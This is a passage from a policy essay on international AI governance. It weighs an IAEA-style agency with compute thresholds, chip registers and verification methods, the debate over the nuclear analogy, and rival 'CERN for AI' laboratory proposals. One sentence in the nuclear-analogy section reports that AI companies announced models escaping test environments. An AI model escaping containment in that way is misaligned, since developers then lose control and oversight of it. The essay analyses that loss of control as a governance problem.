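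The legal scholar Simon Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who both sat on the UN's AI advisory body, want a milder agency, closer to a standards body than an inspectorate. It would keep a global base of evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments learn to regulate, and give them a place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. In their view, a coalition of willing states could start the agency without a universal treaty and without waiting for the United States and China, though they call both countries indispensable in the long run.

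In September 2026 Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once headed the agency that inspects for chemical weapons, published *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*. They argue that humanity has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so with AI (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026). Four days later The Elders, a group of former leaders to which Robinson belongs, called on the United States and China to start negotiating common safety standards.

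### How an agency would work

An agency of the stricter kind could not inspect everyone who uses AI, so it would begin with a threshold. Governments would prefer to regulate by what a model can do, but developers often discover this only after training it, so the usual substitute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Belfield takes 10²⁶ operations as the emerging standard, which is about five times the paper's figure for GPT-4. Belfield expects regulators to raise the threshold over time so that it covers only a few frontier systems.

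A compute threshold is hard to maintain because capable models take less compute to train each year. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Frontier developers have doubled their training compute about every six months, a sixteenfold increase over two years. Suppose the agency sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and raises it in step with the frontier. Two years later the threshold is 1.6 × 10²⁷, but a model as capable as one that was at the original threshold now takes only 10²⁵ operations, 160 times fewer than the new limit. Even if the agency never raises the threshold, that model needs only a tenth of the limit. To keep catching it, the agency would have to lower the threshold year after year and oversee more and more developers. A compute threshold therefore suits a world in which only the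 newest models are dangerous, but if a fixed level of capability is dangerous, it only gives governments some time to prepare, perhaps a few years.

Belfield's plan also includes a register that would give each advanced chip a unique identity number and record its chain of custody. Auditors would check a random sample to see whether the chips were where their owners said. Such tracking is conceivable because few companies are involved. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control. Projections suggest that the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Few organisations could pay for that, so Belfield thinks international rules could focus on five to ten companies.

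States or companies would then make declarations. At first, a developer would notify its government before a large training run and report how it protects the finished model from theft. Later, it might also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually, it might have to wait for permission before starting the run. Data centres would send regular usage reports. The international agency would check that each national regulator collected and examined this material.

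Inspectors would check the declarations. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which would help an agency report on compliance without telling rivals who is ahead. Inspectors might also visit to confirm that the usage reports match the hardware and that nobody has tampered with it, though states would worry about spies among the inspectors. Ho and colleagues suggest that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, could examine large training runs closely without revealing secrets, but they warn that negotiations over verification are always fraught. States agreed on inspections for chemical weapons but failed to agree on them for biological weapons.

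The least developed part of these proposals is what happens after an inspector finds something odd. Altman and his co-authors do not mention who would rule that a project had broken the rules. Ho and colleagues write that it is unclear which procedures would be both legitimate and effective. This matters for AI because the evidence would often be ambiguous. An unanswered challenge might mean a secret training run or a broken network card. Somebody would have to decide quickly which it was, and the company's home government would probably have a seat on the body making the decision.

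The last step is to penalize violations. Within a country, a regulator could halt the run and punish the company. Between countries, Belfield relies on cutting off access to chips, which a handful of governments could do without a UN vote. This would raise *e*, the chance of punishment in the earlier example. The threat would be serious for most countries, which have to import their chips, but much less so for the two that matter most, the United States and China. The United States could lose supplies only if Taiwan and the Netherlands withheld chips and chipmaking machines, and both depend on it for their security. China faced American, Japanese and Dutch export controls on some advanced chips and machines before anyone had set up an agency, so suppliers could not use those products as a new threat. An offer to resume sales might persuade China to join, but only while its own industry lagged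 behind.

The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would reach further, because American and Chinese companies both want foreign customers. Countries with large markets but no frontier AI would gain some influence over those that have it. But so many goods are now made with AI that a strict ban could cover most of a large economy's exports. Few governments would impose that on their main trading partner over a missed inspection. A ban on AI services alone would be a more believable threat.

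### Which checks already exist

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states and looks for an equivalent of each for AI models and for compute. Dismissals of an "IAEA for AI" usually compare nuclear technology and AI only in general terms. The paper takes no position on whether there should be an agency. It rates each tool by technical difficulty, how much cooperation among states it needs, who would be willing to use it, and whether anyone could introduce it within about a year.

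Krawec's feasibility ratings for AI versions of IAEA tools range from high to low. The IAEA runs a database that collects news reports, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one from public information without anybody's consent. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Companies already publish documents about their models' abilities and risks, and could add incidents, results of attempts to break their safeguards, and outside audits, but they would choose what to include. A confidential inventory of every chip and server in a data centre, the AI equivalent of an itemised list of all nuclear material at a site, gets a low rating because it needs a central body with the power to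 demand it.

The tools that carry over most easily do not need an agency, but the one closest to nuclear accounting cannot work until an agency exists. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to prove the method before building the institution. The easier tools are still useful. According to Krawec, the IAEA's system works because inspectors compare states' declarations with what inspections and outside sources show, and a database that exists before the first declaration arrives gives inspectors something to compare it with.

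*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a similar picture from the engineering side. Its taxonomy of hardware checks covers 20 mechanisms and lists five for monitoring.

| Check | What it would reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Usable now, but misses privately owned data centres and customers who spread work among providers |
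| Software that recognises training from power and network use | Whether a cluster of chips is training AI | Usable now where operators cooperate; unproven against deliberate evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is behind a large job | Near-term; providers would need to share information |
| Power metering and infrared images | That a large computing site exists | Usable now for coarse detection; cannot tell AI training from climate simulation |
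| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has performed | Needs research and development |

Detection software has reached 95 percent accuracy in identifying AI training across ten types of model, though the operators were not trying to hide it. Even at that accuracy, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose inspectors watch 1,000 clusters, 20 of which are training in secret, and the software is right 95 percent of the time about both those 20 and the rest. It catches 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28 percent, are real. Inspectors could use the software to decide where to look, but an agency that accused states on this evidence would be wrong most of the time.

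The power used to train an AI model is easier to hide at a small scale. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, which could be hidden in a medium-sized building. The five-gigawatt site that Belfield imagines would draw more than 30,000 times as much.

Meters inside the chips would be the closest equivalent to the nuclear inspector's scales. One design spreads 10,000 small security blocks over a chip, each with an allowance that shrinks as the chip computes, and would take up less than one percent of the chip's area. Nobody has built a working prototype. According to the taxonomy, leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years for development, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. If firms started at the end of 2026, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034,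 though older chips would still have no meter. Nvidia's H100 chip does contain counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could interfere with them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. It also argues that the chance to use them is shrinking, because they depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips. Its author, Samar Ansari, thinks it would be enough for hardware to show when somebody has tampered with it, even if it cannot prevent tampering. The IAEA's seals work in the same way, letting inspectors see that a state has opened a container without stopping it from doing so. This is a sensible standard, but it relies on people to respond when a seal is broken.

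### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

In 2023, according to an essay from CIRSD, a policy institute, Altman joined AI experts such as Rumman Chowdhury and Gary Marcus in promoting an organisation like the IAEA for AI, while several nuclear experts argued against it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis call the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq in the 1980s, but reject the agency as a model for AI.

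*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that safeguards like the IAEA's would not work for AI, mainly because AI is software. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Both leave traces that inspectors can measure, and a state that cannot get either one cannot build the weapon. The paper argues that nothing comparable limits AI, especially as developers release more open-source models.

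The usual reply is that one can count the chips used in training. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two studies that develop this point. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators can exert control through hardware in ways they cannot through data or algorithms. Baker compared AI with nuclear arms control and concluded that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than tasks inspectors have managed before, if negotiators focus on chips and engineers develop the methods in time.

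Afina and Lewis knew that training can require supercomputers, but they were thinking more of what happens afterwards, when millions of people use the result. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can copy them, and a register of chips cannot reverse this. Sastry and colleagues concede this, and also that chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. By counting chips, an agency can learn who is able to make a frontier model, but not who has one.

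Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn dispute this reply in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. They expect that Chinese companies will eventually make the chips they cannot buy, and that better algorithms will reduce the need for the best chips. They also argue that states will have little reason to stockpile controlled chips if slightly weaker open models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military uses.

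The smuggling is weaker evidence against a chip register than it appears, because export controls stop at the point of sale and do not by themselves let officials follow a chip to its final user, as the hardware taxonomy also notes. A register with random audits is meant to make that tracking possible. The other two points are harder to answer, because they would hold even if every chip in the world were registered. Belfield in effect accepts one of them, conceding that large algorithmic improvements, or ways to spread training over many sites, would make the scheme much less compelling. Supporters and critics thus agree that the scheme's value depends on how much compute dangerous models will need in future, but they disagree about the forecast.

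A second objection is that private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled early nuclear technology. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation researcher, drew this distinction in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* The difference is real, but it seems the easiest to deal with. Private utilities own nuclear power stations in Japan, and the IAEA inspects them through an agreement with the Japanese state. An AI agency could likewise deal with governments and leave them to control their companies, which is how the certification plan would work. This would be a problem if a government depended so heavily on its AI companies that it could not control them. Chesterman and Hall treat private power as a reason to have an agency, since most states cannot regulate these companies alone.

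Critics of an inspection agency also argue that nobody agrees on the danger. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, wrote that researchers had not yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world, and that states act together only after they agree that a threat is real. The destructive power of nuclear weapons, by contrast, was clear after Hiroshima. Afina and Lewis also found no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI, and feared that talk of one distracted people from harms that AI was already causing.

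Events have weakened Stewart's first claim, as AI companies have themselves announced that models escaped from test environments. These escapes show that developers can temporarily lose control of a system, but they do not amount to a Hiroshima because they leave open how much harm could follow. Stewart's second claim, about governments, does not depend on who is right about the science. If he is correct, an agency must wait until Washington and Beijing both believe in the danger, whatever evidence already exists. Chesterman and Hall argue against waiting because an agency should prevent the disaster that would convince everyone. Their argument explains why states should act sooner but gives no reason to think that they will.

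Horowitz and Kahn add that AI has many uses and that its strategic value rises gradually. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one transforms its position, whereas a slightly better AI model gives only a slight advantage. AI inspectors would therefore have to enforce an arbitrary threshold, and each state would have reasons to want it set a little higher. This objection applies less to OpenAI's proposal, which covered only superintelligence, because superintelligence might bring a sudden and lasting lead. Horowitz and Kahn allow for this possibility but call superintelligence ambiguous and unproven.

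On this evidence, none of these critics rejects international institutions in order to protect national sovereignty. Afina and Lewis want an international agency for AI modelled on the UN's climate science panel, or a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union. Horowitz and Kahn recommend standards bodies and agreements, and include ICAO among their examples. Ho and colleagues also cite ICAO, as a body that monitors states and whose certification other states enforce by refusing flights. The critics are closer to the certification plan than the titles of their articles imply. They object to one kind of institution, because of features of AI.

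### What the research on the analogy found

To review how scholars use nuclear history when they write about AI, Hatz searched academic databases and the web by keyword for works in English, then searched the reference lists of those works. The review included the 43 works that focused on the risks or governance of AI and explicitly drew lessons from the nuclear domain.

The works fall into four problem areas. The first group studies the early years of nuclear technology, including the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activity under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The second group deals with security and strategy between rivals, and the third proposes international institutions and agreements. The fourth looks at safety regulation within countries, and Hatz finds the work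 in this group fairly optimistic.

The works on institutions often discuss the IAEA, but most stress its limits as a model. Besides the objections above, they mention the agency's trouble with enforcement and the risk that AI will develop faster than an institution can respond. Many authors conclude that nobody should copy a single existing body, and they combine parts of several. Nuclear models are also prominent in a separate review by Maas and Villalobos, which covers proposals for new international AI institutions in general. That review is the source of the seven institutional models mentioned earlier.

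Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear analogy can be useful even if AI does not closely resemble nuclear weapons. Concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence, help describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Nuclear history contains warnings, and finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also instructive. And because statesmen once seriously discussed giving up the bomb to an international authority, equally radical ideas for AI seem less outlandish.

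This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives limited help with building an inspection agency. Such an agency would copy a mechanism directly, and for that purpose, as Hatz also says, similarity matters. The review was also likely to find authors who considered the comparison useful, because it left out works that made no recommendations for AI and works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory. The third use, widening the range of options, deserves some suspicion too. The Baruch Plan shows that people once took a radical plan seriously and that others may do so again, but it failed, and an author who cites it should count that failure when estimating the odds of success.

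### What the authors argue and what they take for granted

The theory's three tests are whether an argument still holds for a different technology, whether its author would drop it if the facts changed, and whether the author supports similar bodies on every issue. The results differ by proposal.

Belfield comes closest in print to answering the second test. The paper names compute as its key assumption and explains what would undermine it, so someone who learned that small clusters could train dangerous models would know to put the plan aside. The first test gives a similar result, since most of the argument for a chip agreement would not apply to gene editing, which needs no rare machines from a few suppliers. But Belfield also expects existing structures to generate their own pressure to close loopholes, harmonise standards and stop free-riding. This premise is general enough to apply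 to fisheries commissions or tax treaties, and the opening argument offers no evidence for it beyond the nuclear regime, which took decades. The American reporting rule, one of the existing structures, was no longer in place four months after the paper appeared.

Altman and his co-authors also base their argument on the nature of AI, or at least of a small class of dangerous technologies, since they mention nuclear energy and synthetic biology as similar cases. They exempt weaker AI from their proposal. Their one reason for hoping that an agency is practical is that compute and energy use can be tracked, which is relevant to detecting violations. They assume without argument that major governments would agree to such an authority and obey it.

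The four problems that Chesterman and Hall want an agency to solve are speed, fragmented national rules, unaccountable companies and unequal benefits. Only speed clearly depends on AI. The other three also apply to medicines, where national rules differ, a few large firms hold much of the power, and poor countries go without. These are good reasons for some international body if such bodies work, so the case depends heavily on a general belief that they do, which Chesterman and Hall do not defend in their article. They say that past technological revolutions show guardrails to be cheaper than repairs, but they give no example. They also admit that UN processes are slow, even though speed is their first reason for acting. Their boldest assumption is that a coalition without the two leading AI powers could build enough legitimacy to matter to those powers later. This is possible, since European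 rules sometimes shape what foreign companies do elsewhere, but Chesterman and Hall offer neither this argument nor any other for the assumption.

The Elders openly express a general belief in international institutions. They argue that because leaders chose to restrict nuclear weapons, ban chemical weapons and repair the ozone layer, leaders can do something similar for AI. An earlier statement by The Elders puts multilateral cooperation and precaution first among its principles. They have called for an international AI safety body since May 2023, and repeated the call after the Seoul summit a year later. This consistency proves little about the second test, because the news about AI in those years mostly gave them more cause for worry. Only a long period of reassuring news would show whether they would change their minds.

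Arguing from the historical record is legitimate, and such an argument is easier to check than the unstated assumptions in the other proposals. Its weakness here is that all three examples are agreements that states did reach. The list omits the treaty on biological weapons, for which states never agreed on verification. That treaty may be the closest match to AI, because it covers a technology with many peaceful uses, small facilities and no single material for inspectors to count.

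## Proposals for a shared AI laboratory

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for at least three different projects. A catch-up laboratory would pool money and computers so that countries without leading AI companies could compete with those that have them. A safety laboratory would study how to make AI safe and share its findings. An exclusive laboratory would build the most advanced AI, while its members banned everyone else from trying. The case for each project depends on different facts, and each needs different members.

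| Project | What has to be true | Who has to join |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up laboratory | Training frontier models costs too much for one member but not for all of them together, and a late starter can still reach the frontier | Fairly rich countries without leading AI companies. They can leave the United States and China out |
| Safety laboratory | Safety methods that work on one company's models also work on others, and companies would use them | Almost any country can help, but the leading companies have to open their models |
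| Exclusive laboratory | Advanced AI is dangerous enough to justify a monopoly, and inspectors could find a secret rival | Every state that could train frontier models, so at least the United States and China |

A person can accept one of these projects and reject the others, and two of them have conflicting aims. The most detailed European plan for a catch-up laboratory ends by arguing that the world needs "multiple centers of innovation", whereas an exclusive laboratory would leave only one.

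### A design for Europe

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI* in early 2025. *Building CERN for AI* proposes a laboratory that would work on trustworthy general-purpose AI. The laboratory would help European industry and security from the start and have the means to work eventually on the world's most advanced systems.

CERN was founded by a treaty, and treaties take years to negotiate. The think tank therefore recommends a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership between public bodies and companies that the European Union (EU) can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Such a body can take private money, sell products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, started work only ten months after it was proposed.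 But the EU's auditors found that it could add only 21 people in 2023, for a total of 36, partly because specialists were hard to find. A laboratory that competed with OpenAI for staff would have more trouble hiring.

Political representatives of the member countries would sit on the governing board. The think tank prefers politicians to scientists here because AI is already political, and a board that looked neutral would invite covert influence. The board would decide strategy and leave daily decisions to the laboratory's managers. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety rules for building and releasing larger models. The Mission Alignment Board would check that the laboratory kept to its purpose and plan how its governance should change as AI became more capable.

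The founders would be the countries of the European Economic Area plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would vote and have access to sensitive research. Partial members would pay less and see only work that needs little security. The laboratory would publish its early models openly, license riskier ones to vetted companies, and run the most dangerous ones only on its own machines.

All this would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The yearly cost would be roughly eight times what CERN's members pay. Since AI chips last about four years, the laboratory's members would soon have to replace many of them.

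### What Europe has built

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted the phrase "CERN for AI", and the Commission has since described several programmes as close to one. The researchers Hoos and Irgens, who chair a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission of playing with words.

The Commission has mostly funded computing centres and competitions. It is building 19 AI factories (computing centres) and has opened a pilot of RAISE, a scheme for fundamental research, according to the European Commission's *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*. In February 2026 it launched a contest to train a single frontier model. The winning consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*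 (2026). In July the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", much larger computing centres with a combined price of €30 billion. It hopes private investors will provide €20 billion of that, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that only about €1 billion was committed when bidding opened, and that the chips will still be American.

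Hoos and Irgens measure such programmes against six features of CERN. CERN is based on a treaty. It takes only public money and answers to no company, single nation or outside body such as the European Commission. Each country sends a scientist as well as a political delegate. Its funding lasts for decades, its work happens in one place, and its visiting scientists take what they learn back home. A set of computing centres with private investors has few of these features.

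The think tank's design would also fail this test, since it has no treaty, invites private funding and puts only politicians on the board. The think tank wants speed and commercial results, while Hoos and Irgens want independence. It is hard to tell who is right from the six features alone, because listing CERN's features doesn't show which ones made it succeed.

In early December 2026, seven European countries launched a joint non-profit laboratory in Paris, the European Future AI Lab. It will combine public computing time with €800 million that private partners have promised over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the opening in the second quarter of 2027. The laboratory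 seems to have come from a plan by France, Germany and the European Commission, which was due to start in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI initiative*. In February 2026 the plan still had no settled funding, location or leader, according to Bertuzzi's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (2026).

Governments have now agreed on a shared laboratory for frontier research, a year or so late and with about a thirtieth of the money the think tank thought necessary. That budget can hardly match the leading companies' spending. Judging by their early interests, which included robots and models of the physical world, the laboratory's planners seem to hope to find a different route to the frontier.

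### Could a group of middle powers catch up?

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) extends the idea beyond Europe. Its 29 authors, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, address "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI resources. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent.

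They argue that a country in the remaining group has two bad choices. If it relies on American or Chinese AI, the supplier can copy its data, worsen the terms or cut it off. If it avoids foreign AI, its economy and armed forces fall behind. They compare four ways to obtain frontier AI: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national company, and forming a partnership. In their view, only a partnership offers competitive models and national control at an affordable price.

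The argument for sharing costs is specific to AI. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, although running it costs more as use grows. States can therefore split the cost of training and each get the whole model.

Sharing the cost of a laboratory works only while one member can't afford it alone but all the members can afford it together. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. Suppose five countries could just afford the 2025 cluster at $600 million each. To buy the 2028 cluster, each would have to pay almost seven times as much, or the group would need about 34 members paying $600 million each.

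Abecassis and colleagues reply that the partnership need not match American spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier for less money by using better methods. That makes a partnership more feasible but also less necessary, because a single country could use the same methods, and France already has Mistral. The case for pooling is strongest when better methods make training affordable for a group but not for a single member, and nobody knows how long costs will stay in that range.

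The blueprint's figures on resources are also less favourable than its conclusion. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 for the United States, nearly 14 times as much. The blueprint relies on five gigafactories to add at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, but the Commission did not invite bids until July 2026. The blueprint also reports that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This count, which includes a Canadian who works in California, shows how many researchers a partnership might recruit but gives little indication of how many would join.

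Two papers from RAND Europe, a research institute, propose more modest aims. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) finds that European AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier and that Europe is not adequately prepared for AI that matches people at most mental work. It recommends that von der Leyen commission a study of how to prepare, before anyone settles on particular measures. *RAND Europe's response to the EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Shamir and Negele, 2025) advises the EU against seeking control of every layer of the technology, since it would still depend on foreign chipmakers. It recommends building enough important infrastructure in the EU to bargain for foreign chips and models, and suggests a target of 15 percent of world AI compute by 2030.

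That advice supports building European data centres but not necessarily a laboratory that trains a frontier model in them. The case for a laboratory depends on whether foreign suppliers would keep a bargain. If they would, gaining bargaining power would cost less than building a laboratory. If they might cut Europe off anyway, as Abecassis and colleagues fear, only a model of its own would protect it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues, much as RAND does, that middle powers cannot match the two leaders at every level and should not try to do without them.

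These judgements are not fully independent, because Maximilian Negele is an author of both RAND papers and of the blueprint, and Daan Juijn worked on both the longer RAND paper and the Brussels think tank's design. The overlap suggests that people who know the subject well can hold both views, or move between them. In about May 2026, a co-author of one "CERN for AI" proposal wrote in a comment on the newsletter Silicon Continent that they had "definitely moved away" from a publicly funded rival to the frontier companies. The same person doubted that Europe could rely on open models, because Chinese ones seemed to be falling further behind. This change of mind suggests that their support for a shared laboratory had not rested only on faith in international cooperation.

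### A laboratory for safety research

Chatham House reports that supporters of a safety laboratory want it to produce tests of model reliability, tools for auditing models, and datasets for finding harmful biases, which companies may neglect because their competitors would also benefit. Such a laboratory would not have to win a race to develop AI. Ho and colleagues included one, an AI Safety Project, among the four institutions they described in 2023.

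The economic argument is sound in principle. If one laboratory finds a good way to detect deception in a model, every developer can use the method without leaving less of it for the others. The argument is also specific to AI, because it depends on methods carrying over from one model to another. If every new model needed its own safety research, sharing results would save little work.

Companies would also have to apply what the laboratory found. The laboratory can make safety methods easier to adopt, but it cannot require companies to use them. Companies have good reason to adopt a method that makes their products more dependable without adding expense or delay. But if a method delays a release by three months, a company in a close race may not use it, however good the science is.

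It is also unclear whether AI safety needs a large laboratory. Physicists share a collider because their experiments require one, whereas AI researchers work in many places. *Prioritizing International AI Research*, a study of CERN's history, concludes that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work in practice. It recommends a panel like the UN's on climate science, in which experts would meet regularly to agree on what AI can do and what threats it poses. The panel would cost much less than a laboratory, but it would summarize existing research and do none of its own, so it could replace a laboratory only if the main problem is a lack of agreement about what scientists already know.

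Some supporters think a shared laboratory would produce results and also help governments trust one another, because scientists from many nations would work there side by side. Chatham House describes CERN as an embodiment of the post-war ideal of science in the service of peace. An article in CERN Courier, a magazine about particle physics, calls the CERN model greatly underused and argues for more organisations like it to deal with global problems. The article's argument would apply equally well to fusion energy or vaccines, so it reflects a general belief in scientific cooperation. CERN's history is the natural place to check whether that belief is correct.

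One reason for doubt is specific to AI. Physicists at CERN can share everything because discoveries like the Higgs boson can't be turned into weapons. The think tank's design for Europe, by contrast, would keep sensitive research in secure facilities, closed to partial members. Scientists would then work most closely with colleagues from countries that already trusted each other. An American and a Chinese researcher might work together on a benchmark for bias, but not on the models that worry their governments.

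Researchers also stand to gain computers, jobs and funding from a large public laboratory. Rüland's *How to lobby for large international science projects* treats the campaign for a CERN for AI as an example of scientific lobbying. Some support may therefore come from professional interest, which would make it weak evidence about AI or international institutions.

### One project and no others

The exclusive laboratory is the most demanding proposal and dates mainly from 2023. That April the technology investor Ian Hogarth, who went on to chair Britain's AI Safety Institute, described "the Island" in an essay for the *Financial Times*. Researchers trying to build what he called God-like AI would work in a highly secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would make all other attempts illegal, and a system could leave the Island for commercial use only once its builders had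 proved it safe. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for moving potentially dangerous research from for-profit companies to an intergovernmental body.

In October 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. MAGIC would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development by everyone else and share the benefits of MAGIC's work among themselves. Companies could still make narrower systems. The three say they do not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what laws would be needed to enforce it.

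The case for such a body starts with the claim that a single badly made AI system could do irreversible harm to everyone. Forbidding competition is justified only if this is true, since it would mean that every extra project, even a careful one, adds to the risk of disaster. But the claim doesn't show that governments would hand their best technology to a common body and then obey its rules. To believe they would, MAGIC's supporters need a very high opinion of what international institutions can do, higher than they would need to support a catch-up or safety laboratory.

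The membership problem is also much harder. If the United States joined and China did not, the members would be stopping their own companies while Chinese ones continued. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion about a plan to halt dangerous development altogether. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with verification central because the parties do not trust each other.

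Belfield suggests beginning without China. The United States and its allies would set up a public-private partnership, test it with a pilot project, increase their investment in stages, bring in the remaining allied projects, and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The race among American companies would therefore last through most of the plan. Until the final stage, the partnership would also be a very large competitor in a race with China, and Beijing might respond by merging its own companies.

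In *A Joint International AI Lab*, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) compare an international laboratory with a national "AGI Manhattan Project". They use laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses as a model for the international laboratory's rules, and consider how it should respond if its work revealed a threat to global security.

Demis Hassabis revived the idea of a shared laboratory at Davos in January 2026, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026), which quotes a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright. An interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one. "I think so", he answered. He said he had always hoped that, as AGI approached, the best scientists would complete "the final steps" together in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers, economists and others helping to decide what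 the technology was for.

Hassabis added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be useless without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". Wright pointed out that Hassabis risks little by making the offer, since nobody expects all his competitors to accept. This is fair, but it is also reasonable to require that the others stop too, because a company that stopped alone would only lose its place. Hassabis favors cooperation because of how close AGI is, but his doubts about achieving it concern governments, so better AI research would not remove them.

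### Companies that already have the people and the chips

The founder of a CERN for AI has to persuade researchers to leave well-paid jobs at companies with far more computing power than any public laboratory. CERN faced less competition for physicists when it began, because no company had a giant particle collider and few physicists could have found one elsewhere in Europe.

A laboratory meant to catch up with the leading companies would have the most trouble competing with them, because it needs both the people and the chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* concedes that a public project could easily lose the competition for talent. It proposes hiring a few famous researchers who would attract others, as the British and American AI safety institutes did. Those institutes are encouraging examples, but they hired people to examine models,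 and a public body has an obvious appeal for that work. Someone who wants to build the most capable model in the world has less reason to leave the company that is building it.

A safety laboratory needs fewer chips but would depend on companies to give it access to their models. Chatham House warns that moving safety researchers into a public institution would also take them away from the systems they are meant to monitor. It may be better for them to stay inside the companies, although their employers have a commercial interest in the results. Some safety research, including much of the work on how neural networks function internally, doesn't need access to the newest models. A safety laboratory could start with that and seek legal rights of access later.

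To create an exclusive laboratory, governments would have to merge the companies, buy them or close their frontier research. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, compares AI developers to people who could put up a better and safer building by joining forces. He admits that the main obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan, especially one that fits the incentives of companies and countries. The comparison leaves out what each builder would give up. A company that expects to lead the market loses a great deal by joining, while the company furthest behind gains the most. Governments could compel American companies to merge only if the US government wanted it, so that government would hold the decisive power over an international project.

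### Adding a racer, leaking secrets, delaying laws

A catch-up laboratory would add another team to the race. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with moderate enmity and capability (h = 0.5 and μ = 2), a sixth team raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 33 percent. But the model assumes that the newcomer has as good a chance as the others, and a laboratory a year behind the frontier is unlikely to push the others into cutting corners. This reply undermines the case for the laboratory, because one too weak to worsen the race is also too weak to free its members from foreign suppliers. A better reply is that public owners may care less about finishing first and could merge with other teams or stop. Whether they would depends on how governments respond to pressure from voters and generals.

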